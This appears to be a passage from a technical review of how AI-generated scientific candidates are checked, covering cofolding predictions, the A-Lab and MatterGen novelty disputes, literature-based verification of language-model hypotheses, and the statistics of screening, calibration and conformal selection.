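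Another test produced errors that such a check would miss. The team replaced ATP's negative phosphates with groups carrying one to three positive charges, which the pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the site when the charge reached +3, while the other two hardly moved it. None of these predictions had clashes or distorted bonds, but in the simulations the altered ligands never stayed bound.

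The models may also overreact. Adding methyl groups to glucose weakens its binding to another enzyme. When Masters and colleagues tested this, Chai-1 moved the sugar away after the first methyl group. They treat this as the expected response, but in their own simulation glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81 percent of the time.

Researchers altered the binding sites of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands that it had placed correctly before the changes stayed in the same position. High confidence scores didn't help much in identifying these cases. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the ligand was in its original position in 78 percent of the unaltered complexes and 42 to 52 percent of the altered ones.

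The likely reason is that these models rely heavily on related proteins. A search for relatives probably returns the same ones after a few changes to the binding site, so much of the model's input does not change. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, found the same insensitivity in whole proteins. Across 200 proteins, AlphaFold 3's predicted structures stayed the same when the researchers changed up to 40 percent of the amino acids, even for proteins known to switch to a different fold after such changes.

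A cofolding program has to put the ligand somewhere, though, and the old pocket may be as good a guess as any. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested the models on the more ordinary task of placing ligands in the intact pocket of a coronavirus protein, using measured structures that date from after the models' training data ended. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 each placed more than half of the 557 ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions. The models are therefore useful for predicting how a ligand fits an intact pocket, but unreliable for predicting whether it binds at all, for instance after a mutation that makes a virus resistant to a drug.

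*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) proposes using agreement between predicted structures as a sign of accuracy. Checking for agreement should catch random errors, but not errors the models share. In the glycine test, for example, all four models agreed, and they would have agreed whether or not ATP still bound.

### The A-Lab dispute

For crystals, a laboratory also has to establish what it has made and whether anyone has made it before. At A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the products scattered X-rays. Each crystal structure produces its own pattern of peaks, but two structures can have nearly identical patterns. Software compared each product's pattern with the target's and changed the recipe if the synthesis had failed. In 2023, the team reported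 that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystals, and were missing from the main database of measured ones. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none was new. Their main objection concerns disorder, meaning that different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. In a mixture of table salt and potassium chloride, for example, sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same kind of site in no fixed pattern.

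Quantum-mechanical calculations need a definite atom at every position, so databases of calculated crystals contain ordered versions of disordered materials. An ordered version has a different symmetry and often a larger repeating unit, and software lists it as a separate compound. In reality, the atoms may mix at random and form a material chemists have known for decades.

Mg₃NiO₄ is a good example. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel alternate in a regular pattern, which should add a peak at an angle of about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak. The compound instead looks like an ordinary random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The repeating unit of such a mixture changes in proportion to its composition, from 4.1718 Å for pure nickel oxide to 4.2140 Å for pure magnesium oxide. A-Lab's product measured 4.2031 Å, so the share of magnesium should be

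(4.2031 - 4.1718) / (4.2140 - 4.1718) = 0.74

which is almost exactly the three-quarters in the recipe.

Sometimes X-rays can't settle the question. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered forms of Pb₄Sn₂Sb₂O₁₃ have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues argue that the known compound is then the better explanation. (It belongs to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.)

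A later analysis found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 compounds that A-Lab had classed as full successes, including two made with human help.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray data very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
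| The compound was already in the database of measured crystals | 3 |

The critics' strongest argument is that if order is the only difference between a "new" compound and a known one, whoever claims the discovery has to demonstrate the order. This argument doesn't depend on the critics' own fits, which use X-ray data reconstructed from published graphs and which they don't present as definitive. It also doesn't depend on the ordered compounds being impossible, which the critics don't claim, since another recipe might produce some of them.

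The best defence of A-Lab is that its main purpose was to automate synthesis. Its co-leader Gerbrand Ceder accepted in Chemistry World (2024) that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Susan Latturner, a chemist who wasn't involved, told the magazine that the approach was worthy of high-level publication, although a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the robots had made.

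*Nature*, which had published the original paper, later issued a correction. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, say that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining successes, with four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this reanalysis. (These 36 are not the same set as the critics' 36, which is a coincidence of counting.)

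The correction supports the claim that robots can follow a computer's recipe and usually get the intended product, but withdraws the claim of 41 discoveries. It doesn't fully settle the dispute over atomic order, because a reanalysis of the same X-ray patterns can't distinguish tin from antimony. That uncertainty matters a great deal when counting discoveries, though it may not matter to a company that wants a material with a certain composition.

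### How to catch a known compound

The same problem appeared in MatterGen, Microsoft's diffusion model for crystals. Its developers checked its predictions against a large reference set, chose an apparently new compound, TaCr₂O₆, and made it in a disordered form. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the disordered compound has the same structure as TaCrO₄, which was first reported in 1971 and was in the reference set.

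Charge balance could not have revealed this, because TaCr₂O₆ is TaCrO₄ plus CrO₂ and the charges cancel in both. The descriptions of the two structures also looked different because they used different orientations. Even after Juelsholt rotated the older structure by 90 degrees to match the newer one, the oxygen atom was at (0.295, 0.705, 0) in the older structure and (0.197, 0.197, 0.5) in the newer one. But the crystal's symmetry turns each position into a set of four, and the two sets are the same within the measurement error, with coordinates that differ by only 0.008.

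A better novelty check would first give the same label to all metals that could share a site, then look for the smallest repeating unit. With tantalum and chromium both labelled M, TaCr₂O₆ becomes MO₂, and its repeating unit shrinks to a third of its length. This is rutile, a structure many metal oxides have. The check would also have to ignore small distortions. MatterGen's Mn₅Fe₃O₈ has a repeating unit 1.96 times as long as it is wide. If the ratio were exactly 2 and the metals were interchangeable, it would have the same structure as table salt.

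This check should prompt further tests rather than automatic rejection, because some ordered compounds are real. Chalcopyrite, for instance, differs from a simpler structure only in the regular arrangement of its copper and iron. The next step is to see whether a known compound explains the measured pattern. Juelsholt fitted the known structure to MatterGen's published data and got a much better fit than the original. In the new fit, the metal atoms were 43 percent tantalum and 57 percent chromium, closer to the known compound's 50:50 than to the target's 33:67.

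The original fit also implied that the atoms did not vibrate at all, which is physically impossible. Checking the fitted values would have exposed this error. Juelsholt's fit relied on a guess about the X-ray instrument, so the composition it gave could also be wrong, though it changed little under other assumptions.

Chemists disagree about whether a new ratio of known ingredients counts as a new material. It might if the ratio gave better properties. MatterGen's developers wanted a material that resists compression, but their sample had a bulk modulus (a measure of this resistance) of 169 gigapascals, below the known compound's 181. Even so, Juelsholt's subtitle, *MatterGen predicts compounds from the training dataset*, overstates the evidence. Apart from this compound and some iron-based oxides that the developers had already flagged as probably disordered, Juelsholt found no known compounds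 among MatterGen's public predictions.

Juelsholt concludes that a person must inspect every prediction, which would offset much of the time the model saves. Smit and Garcia (2026) likewise argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI must be combined with deep chemical insight. But software could do much of this inspection, including the rotation and the relabelling, and leave the doubtful cases to a chemist.

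A novelty check would also need a good database. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, so a search there can't find a disordered match. It also lists a rutile form of Ta₂CrO₆ as experimentally verified, although real crystals with that much tantalum have a distorted structure. A check that relied on this incorrect entry could reject a correct prediction.

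## Checking language-model hypotheses against the literature

A theorem prover can check Langmuir's formula because every symbol in it has one meaning and the theory has only five axioms. Hypotheses written in English rarely meet these conditions. For example, *BioDisco* (Ke, George and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that proposed a hypothesis about GPR153, a receptor protein. According to the hypothesis, activating GPR153 in the muscle cells of blood vessels makes inflammatory genes more active through the YAP/TAZ signalling pathway, and this thickens the vessel's inner wall after an injury.

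That sentence makes at least three claims: GPR153 increases the activity of inflammatory genes, the effect passes through YAP/TAZ, and this thickens the wall. It can be true only if these cells carry the receptor. The word "through" is vague, because YAP/TAZ might account for all of the effect or only a little of it.

The relevant knowledge is also scattered across papers. The program found one reporting that GPR153 makes inflammatory genes more active in these cells by regulating a signalling molecule called cAMP. This supports the claim about the genes but leaves the one about YAP/TAZ open, since cAMP may not act on that pathway. To find out whether it does, a checker needs other papers, which may not mention GPR153.

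### From a sentence to a score

A typical checking program first uses a language model to split the hypothesis, and often the reasoning behind it, into claims that can be checked separately. A search engine then looks for passages about each claim. BM25, a common ranking formula, ranks documents higher if they share words with the claim, especially rare words, so the search can miss a paper that uses a different name for a gene in the claim.

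Next, a language model compares each claim with the passages and labels it supported, contradicted or unknown. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) uses these three labels to check whether an abstract supports the claim that cites it. Small details can change the label, so *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) instructs the model to pay attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "greater than", and to use only the evidence supplied. Even with that instruction, a model may rely on a familiar theory when the evidence contradicts it.

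Finally, the program combines the labels. The simplest score is

groundedness = (number of claims the evidence supports) / (number of claims)

*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents KnowHD, a checker that scores a hypothesis by the share of its claims that the evidence supports. It gives no credit for a contradicted claim or for an unknown one. Suppose two hypotheses rest on five claims each, and the evidence supports four of them. If good experiments contradict the fifth claim of one hypothesis, and nobody has studied the fifth claim of the other, both score 80 percent. A laboratory should drop the contradicted hypothesis, but the other may be exactly what it is looking for. A screen for hypotheses that contradict theory therefore has to report contradicted claims separately from unknown ones.

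An average can also make a chain of reasoning look stronger than it is. If each step depends on the one before, a single false step ruins a ten-step argument, even when the other nine are well supported.

### TruthHypo and KnowHD

To test whether groundedness is related to truth, Xiong's team needed questions whose answers they knew but the models did not. They built a benchmark called TruthHypo from PubTator 3.0, a database of relationships that software extracts from biomedical papers. Each question names two things, and the model must propose how they are related and explain its reasoning.

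| Pair | Possible answers, with the number of questions for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and gene | Positive correlation 328, negative correlation 478, no relation 403 | 1,209 |
| Disease and gene | Stimulates 104, inhibits 75, no relation 89 | 268 |
| Gene and gene | Positive correlation 247, negative correlation 118, no relation 182 | 547 |

The team treated links from papers published before 2023 as known and took test links from papers published from 2024 onwards. They removed any test pair that already had a link in the older set, and kept only links that more than one paper reported. The models' training data came from before 2024, so this mostly prevents a model from reproducing a memorized answer. But a link that first appeared in 2023 and again in 2024 could apparently stay in the test, and a model might have learned it from the 2023 paper.

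The team tested four models, which are now old. Each answered from memory alone, then with the older links, older papers, or both.

| Model | Memory only | With known links | With papers | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 43.7% | 44.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0% | 60.2% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.8% | 58.7% | 56.7% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.8% | 62.2% | 60.8% | 67.0% |

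Always giving the most common answer for each kind of pair would score 41 percent. The smallest model scored only slightly higher than that, and with both sources it scored lower. The models were better at identifying that two things were related than at identifying how. The difference matters in medicine, where a drug that raises a protein's activity may have the opposite effect on a patient from one that lowers it.

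KnowHD then scored how well grounded the reasoning behind the answers was, and answers with better-grounded reasoning were more often right. On chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini with both sources was right 61 percent of the time overall, but 73 percent of the time when its reasoning scored above 80 percent for groundedness.

The team next had GPT-4o-mini write five hypotheses for each question and used the KnowHD score to select the most grounded one. The table compares this method with taking a single answer and with taking a majority vote among several answers.

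| Information given to the model | Single answer | Majority vote | Most grounded of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 61.9% | 59.8% |
| Known links | 58.7% | 60.6% | 61.5% |
| Papers | 56.7% | 56.8% | 58.9% |
| Both | 59.9% | 60.5% | 63.4% |

The best gain over a single answer is 3.5 percentage points, or about 71 more correct hypotheses out of 2,024. This gain is useful but modest for a method that requires writing five hypotheses and checking every claim in each. When the model worked from memory, a simple vote did better than this method.

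Groundedness is also a poor way to compare hypotheses that come from different set-ups. Giving GPT-4o-mini papers to read raised its average groundedness by 6 to 9 points on all three kinds of pair, but lowered its accuracy by 1 to 6 points. Groundedness probably rose because the model repeated statements from the papers, and KnowHD, which searches the same collection, easily found support for them. If so, the score partly measures how closely the reasoning follows its sources, which it can do and still reach the wrong conclusion.

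For a human evaluation of open-ended hypotheses, which have no fixed list of answers, GPT-4o-mini wrote five hypotheses for each research background. The team kept 54 pairs in which one hypothesis was much more grounded than the other (84 percent versus 41 percent on average). Two experts chose the hypothesis they thought more likely to be true, and 59 percent of the time it was the more grounded one.

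A one-sided test gives the reported p-value of 0.027 if all 108 judgments are treated as independent, but the experts judged the same pairs and agreed on 80 percent of them. Counting each pair once would give a p-value of about 0.09. The experts also judged only plausibility, and nobody tested the hypotheses in a laboratory. The result is weak evidence that groundedness helps with open-ended hypotheses, although it agrees in direction with the benchmark result.

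### Confidence compared with evidence

Searching the literature takes time, so it would be convenient if a model's own uncertainty revealed its errors. One way to measure this is semantic entropy. A program asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates

-Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. Ten identical answers give 0, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. A high value indicates that the model is guessing.

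*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with others on questions about scientists. Each question describes someone in terms that fit two similar scientists, then adds a fact that rules out one of them. Each method had to detect wrong answers from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect detection scores 1.

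| Detector | Basis | All questions | Questions where the model knew both relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement between answers | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Disagreement between answers | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Three other detectors | The model's internal activations | 0.57 to 0.66 | 0.57 to 0.73 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided | Scientists' full profiles | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | Scientists' full profiles | 0.99 | 0.93 |

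Semantic entropy detected errors barely better than chance because the model often repeated the same wrong answer, and entropy is zero when every answer is the same. The contrastive check, which compares the evidence for one scientist with the evidence for the other, caught nearly all the errors.

The comparison is uneven, as Hu's team acknowledges, because the evidence checks received complete profiles and the other detectors did not. It also bears only indirectly on hypotheses, because no document answers a question that nobody has studied in the way that a profile answers questions about a scientist. In TruthHypo, where the answers were missing from the older literature, a majority vote helped more than groundedness when the model worked from memory. Agreement between answers can therefore provide some information about a hypothesis, even though it provided almost none about the scientists.

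The gap between the one-sided and contrastive checks may be the more useful result for screening. Evidence that a gene affects a disease often fits both "the gene promotes the disease" and "the gene protects against it". A checker that looks only for support could approve either, so it should also look for evidence that favours the opposite hypothesis.

Larger and newer models also need outside evidence. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used little reasoning and was given only the two names, it chose the wrong scientist 24 percent of the time. In 61 percent of these errors, it correctly answered separate questions about both relevant facts. When it was given the profiles, its error rate fell to 0.2 percent.

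### Recalled and retrieved evidence

A model can also cite evidence from memory, but it may hallucinate that evidence. Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, asked eight older models about 17 causal hypotheses, such as whether poor circulation in the veins causes foot ulcers. Clinicians had judged 11 of them true and six false. Most models accepted all 11 true hypotheses, but none rejected more than three of the false ones. Five of the eight got 12 right, one more than they would have got by accepting every hypothesis.

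Their references were worse. The share of cited papers that existed ranged from 0 percent for Mistral to 58 percent for Gemini Pro, and the quotations were rarely genuine. The study is small, and its instructions told the model to imagine it was trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis, which may have encouraged agreement.

Newer models invent fewer references but still invent some. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reference as verifiable if its title matches a real paper and at least one identifier leads to that paper. By this standard, 78 percent of responses from Claude Opus 4.6 and 76 percent from GPT-5.5 were verifiable, compared with 47 percent from GPT-4o. A real paper may still not support the claim it is cited for, so a checker has to retrieve and read the text.

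Retrieval also has problems, even with a recent model. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 718 claims from expert-maintained databases in molecular biology, nuclear physics and astronomy. A typical claim is that one protein activates another, or that a certain object is a planet. For each claim, a system could answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain".

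On 406 of the biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts matched the experts' only 60 percent of the time when it was given one expert-chosen abstract. With five abstracts from a simple search, agreement fell to 52 percent. In both cases the model answered "refute" too often because it counted a failure to find support as evidence against the claim. In a screen, this error would produce false negatives and do the most harm to new ideas, which have the least published support.

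Ai's team built ProClaim, a program that searches more carefully. It keeps a record of facts outside the model's working text, each labeled with its source and whether it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The record guides the next search. A small neural network then scores whether the evidence is sufficient, and the program stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds.

ProClaim matched the experts on 73 percent of all the claims. Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents with the same search tools, each matched them on 68 percent. Much of the benefit came from breaking papers into facts. On a sample of 200 claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the experts 77 percent of the time when it was given the extracted facts, 70 percent when it was given the full papers, and 65 percent when it was given the abstracts.

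These scores count "uncertain" as a failure, which penalizes cautious systems. Claude Code agreed with the experts on 22 percent of the nuclear physics claims, but it answered "uncertain" on 65 percent. It agreed with them on about 63 percent of the claims it did answer, compared with 81 percent for ProClaim. In screening, "uncertain" is often the correct label, since the laboratory learns from it that the literature hasn't settled the matter.

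All these claims concern questions that experts had already reviewed. For a new hypothesis, even a perfect literature search might find nothing decisive, and a laboratory would then need to predict the experiment's result.

### What a missing link means

Some programs check hypotheses against a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things, such as "drug A inhibits protein B". A graph is quicker to search than a collection of papers, and a person can inspect each step of an argument that follows its links. A matching link supports the hypothesis, and an opposite link contradicts it. Usually the graph contains neither. The hypothesis may be false, unstudied or a discovery, or the link may be in a paper that the graph's builders missed.

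Programs treat claims that are absent from the literature in opposite ways. KnowHD gives an unsupported claim a score of zero. *Hakken* (2026) describes a program that keeps only absent claims, removing any predicted link that the graph already contains and treating the rest as new. This step barely reduced the number of predictions, from 1,543,297 to 1,524,046. The program then kept the top three for each entity, which left 2,804, and experts eventually chose three for laboratory tests.

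That is unsurprising, because very few pairs of entries in a graph are directly linked. In *HypoKG*, Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026) built a graph from three biochemical databases, with 17,449 entries and 31,709 links. About 152 million pairs are possible, so only about one in 4,800 has a direct link.

TruthHypo has the same weakness. A third of the test consists of "no relation" questions, which use pairs with no direct link in the database. If a model proposes a real but unpublished relationship for one of these pairs, the benchmark marks the answer wrong.

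BioDisco, the program that proposed the GPR153 hypothesis, combines a graph with searches of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. One language model writes a hypothesis and another scores it for novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability. Other models then look for more evidence and revise the hypothesis, for up to three rounds. On 300 TruthHypo questions, BioDisco proposed the right relationship 82 to 90 percent of the time.

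That score is much higher than GPT-4o's 67 percent, but it comes from a different test. Ke's team left out the "no relation" questions, so guessing would score about 50 percent. They also let BioDisco search papers published up to December 2024. The test links come from papers published from 2024 onwards, so its searches may have returned some of the answers.

The other test had a stricter date limit. BioDisco used a model trained on data up to September 2021, and papers up to December 2022, to write hypotheses on 134 topics from papers published in August 2023. Its hypotheses resembled the published ones much more than published hypotheses on different topics resembled each other (a median similarity of 0.68 against 0.34). But any two statements about the same topic tend to be similar, even contradictory ones such as "this gene causes the disease" and "this gene prevents the disease". Nine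 experts who rated a sample of BioDisco's hypotheses found the revised versions more novel but not clearly easier to verify.

Almahfouz Nasser, Pesantez Borja and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a graph from 1,650 sources on bladder cancer and the computer analysis of tissue images. Their program looks for paths through the graph that might explain a disease and scores each one by

(w₁ × logic + w₂ × relevance + w₃ × novelty + w₄ × surprise) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

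with larger weights on novelty and surprise. Suppose, for illustration, that these two have a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. A path with good logic and relevance (0.9 each) but little novelty (0.3) or surprise (0.2) scores 0.47. One with weak logic (0.4) and middling relevance (0.5) but high novelty and surprise (0.9 each) scores 0.75. This helps a search find neglected ideas, but it also favours paths for which little evidence exists, so a separate check has to remove the bad ones.

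SAGE checks a hypothesis by having language models debate it. One model argues that the hypothesis is new, another searches six databases for papers that overlap with it or refute it, and a third acts as judge. SAGE's team tested the approach on past proposals that they had sorted into five grades, from breakthrough to refuted or badly flawed. A single model matched the team's grade 56 percent of the time. Three models scoring separately reached 81 percent, and letting them debate when they disagreed raised this to 91 percent.

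One test case was the 2014 claim that stress could turn ordinary cells into stem cells, known as STAP cells. It scored 1.5 out of 10 in the debate, after the search found eight papers refuting it and three failed attempts to repeat it. The method can therefore find published refutations, but screening has to work before anyone has tried to repeat a claim. AlphaFold 2 scored 9.5 in a debate that used only papers from before December 2019. That score is hard to interpret because the models' training data probably included its later success.

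Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that an idea can be new, consistent with a graph and still false, and that debates between models may favour whichever idea the judge finds most persuasive. Okonkwo's team found some evidence of the second problem. They traced 550 paths through their graph, each from an enzyme to a rare disease, and had six models write hypotheses about them. For 94.5 percent of the enzyme-disease pairs, they found no PubMed paper that mentioned both.

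Other language models scored the hypotheses out of 25. Those written from only the names of the enzyme and the disease averaged 16.7, while those written from the full path averaged about 15. The full path helped on one criterion, whether the strength of the claim matched the evidence. When the team shuffled the path's middle steps, that score fell by 0.8 on a five-point scale, so the models had been using their order. But a laboratory that ranked the hypotheses by total score would tend to choose the ones written without the evidence.

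## Filtering by predicted success rate

A candidate can pass every check against axioms, atomic rules and published papers and still fail in the laboratory, so a researcher wants to know how likely it is to succeed before paying for a test. The savings depend heavily on how rare true candidates are.

### The cost of a confirmed discovery

Let b be the base rate and C the cost of verifying one candidate. A laboratory that tests candidates at random needs 1/b tests on average to find a true one, so each confirmed discovery costs C/b.

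Now add a screen that costs c per candidate and passes a share s of the true candidates and a share f of the wrong ones. For each candidate that enters, the laboratory pays c and then, with probability bs + (1 - b)f, pays C as well. The candidate becomes a confirmed discovery with probability bs. The cost per confirmed discovery is therefore

[c + (bs + (1 - b)f)C] / (bs)

The table uses s = 80%, f = 5%, c = $10 and C = $10,000.

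| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per discovery without a screen | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Cost per discovery with the screen | $73,125 | $646,875 |
| – spent on screening | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| – spent on verifying the true candidate | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| – spent on verifying false positives | $61,875 | $624,375 |
| Hit rate with the screen | 13.9% | 1.6% |

At either base rate, the screen cuts the cost per discovery by a factor of about 14 to 15. But at 0.1 percent, the laboratory still tests 62 false positives for every true candidate, and these tests account for nearly all of the cost. Reducing f from 5 to 1 percent would lower the cost per discovery to about $147,000. Catching every true candidate but leaving f at 5 percent would lower it only to about $520,000.

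The lower base rate is more realistic for drugs. *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery* reports that when laboratories test large collections of compounds without first predicting which will be active, most find that well under 1 percent are. In one test of 284,220 compounds against an opioid receptor, 51 were active, or 0.018 percent. The true average is probably lower than the published results suggest, because laboratories that find nothing are less likely to publish.

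The screen also rejects a fifth of the true candidates, or 20 of the 100 expected among 10,000 candidates at a base rate of 1 percent. To recover them, the laboratory would have to test all 9,425 rejected candidates, at about $4.7 million per discovery. If more candidates are available, it could instead screen another 2,500 and expect 20 new discoveries at the usual $73,000 each. This makes up for the loss only if the new discoveries are as good as the rejected ones, and they may not be, because a screen may reject the most unusual true candidates.

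Rearranging the formula shows when a screen is worth having. It lowers the cost per discovery if

c < (1 - b)(s - f)C

which at a base rate of 1 percent is $7,425. So even quite an expensive screen can pay for itself, and many projects use several in a row.

### Which candidates to test, and in what order

If a candidate has probability p of being true and a confirmed discovery is worth V, a test that costs C is worthwhile when pV > C, or p > C/V. With C = $10,000 and V = $200,000, the threshold is 5 percent. In the first column of the table, candidates that pass the screen have a 13.9 percent probability of being true, well above the threshold. Those in the second column fall short of it, so the laboratory needs a better screen or a different project.

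Under this rule, a candidate that contradicts an established theory can still be worth testing, but only if success would be very valuable. If such a candidate has a 0.1 percent chance of being right, a $10,000 test makes sense only if overturning the theory would be worth more than $10 million.

When the budget can't cover every worthwhile test, the laboratory should usually start with the test that has the highest expected value per dollar, pV/C. If it will stop after one success, it should order the tests by p/C, highest first. With two candidates, testing candidate 1 first costs C₁ + (1 - p₁)C₂ on average, and testing candidate 2 first costs C₂ + (1 - p₂)C₁. The first cost is lower when p₁/C₁ > p₂/C₂.

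| Candidate | Chance of success | Value | Cost of test | Expected value per dollar | Chance of success per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | $100,000 | $10,000 | 3 | 3% |
| Y | 5% | $2,000,000 | $50,000 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Z | 10% | $200,000 | $4,000 | 5 | 2.5% |

A laboratory that wants the most value should test Z, then X, then Y, while one that needs a single success should test X first. The value ranking can fail when one test uses most of the budget. With a budget of exactly $50,000, testing Y alone has an expected profit of $50,000, compared with $36,000 for X and Z together. Both rankings also treat outcomes as independent. Candidates from the same chemical family tend to fail together, so after one failure the laboratory should lower p for the rest of that family.

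*TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems choose experiments, points out that a researcher who can already predict a result can save the budget for experiments with uncertain outcomes. This applies to experiments meant to guide later work, but a candidate hypothesis with a 95 percent chance of being true still needs a test if anyone is going to rely on it.

### Calibration

These rules need a calibrated probability, and a model's score may not be one. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the candidates to which it gives a 30 percent chance of success do succeed. An uncalibrated model can still rank candidates very well. *On the Selectivity of Generative Models in Structure-Based Drug Design* (2026) uses Boltz-2's predicted binding probabilities mainly to rank molecules for each protein, because the probabilities are not calibrated across proteins. A ranking is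 enough to choose which molecule to test first, but not to decide whether any of them is worth spending $10,000 to test.

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (forecast - outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) used it to assess forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed, not whether the drugs worked. All the models were too pessimistic on average, forecasting 66 to 71 percent when 75 percent of trials were completed. DeepSeek forecast exactly 0 or 100 percent for 85 percent of the trials and scored 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from forecasting the base rate for every trial.

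The team then applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to convert new forecasts. After this correction, DeepSeek's score fell to 0.148, and the best model, Claude, scored 0.091. Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, so it can correct overconfidence but can't fix a bad ranking.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a team calibrates a model on a dataset in which half the compounds are active, and the model gives a new compound an 80 percent chance of being active, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1 percent of the new pool is active, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, and the compound's odds fall to 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4 percent. This assumes that the scores of active and inactive compounds are each distributed as before. A team that used the original 80 percent would expect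 about 20 times as many successes as it would get.

### Why the top candidates disappoint

Even if every prediction is unbiased, the highest of many will be too high on average, because random error helped to put it first. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 100 options it would average about 2.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

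Real candidates do differ, so a high score is partly earned. Let h be the share of the variation in the predictions that comes from true differences,

h = (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a candidate's true value is

average + h × (prediction - average)

Suppose the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so h is one half. The best of 1,000 predictions will be about 4.6 above the average. That candidate's true value will be about 2.3 above the average, which is still very good but only half the predicted margin.

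The bias gets worse if most candidates are harmful and the laboratory keeps whatever seems to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by 1 unit, measured with an error of standard deviation 1. About 16 percent of such changes will look like improvements, and their measurements will be too high by 1.53 units on average. A second, independent measurement of the selected changes removes the bias, because its error played no part in selecting them.

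Unequal errors cause more trouble because the least certain predictions can dominate the top of the list. Suppose the true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One candidate has a prediction of 5 with an error of 3, and another has a prediction of 3 with an error of 0.5. The correction changes their estimates to 0.5 and 2.4, so the laboratory should test the second candidate first.

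Large errors are most likely where a model has little training data. Many outputs that contradict theory fall there, because no real example breaks the law. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated overall, but the option it ranks highest has no real benefit. Searching for the best option favors the sparse region where the model is wrong. A good average score on old data therefore offers little protection, but checking candidates against the theory can remove some of these before ranking.

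### Conformal selection

Conformal selection takes the scores of any model and produces a list of candidates with a limit on the expected share of failures. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed it for problems such as drug screening. When each outcome is simply success or failure, one version works like this:

1. Train a model on some of the candidates that have already been through testing, and set aside n others as a calibration set.
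2. Use the model to score the calibration set and m new candidates.
3. For each new candidate, count the calibration candidates that failed despite scoring at least as high. Call this number F, and calculate p = (1 + F)/(n + 1).
4. Choose q, the largest acceptable share of false selections. Sort the new candidates from the smallest p to the largest, and find the largest k for which the kth value of p is at most qk/m. Select the first k candidates.

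Here p estimates how often a random candidate scores this high and fails, not the chance of success. So mp estimates the number of failures among the new candidates with scores this high. The condition in step 4 is the same as mp/k ≤ q, so the estimated failures are at most a share q of the list.

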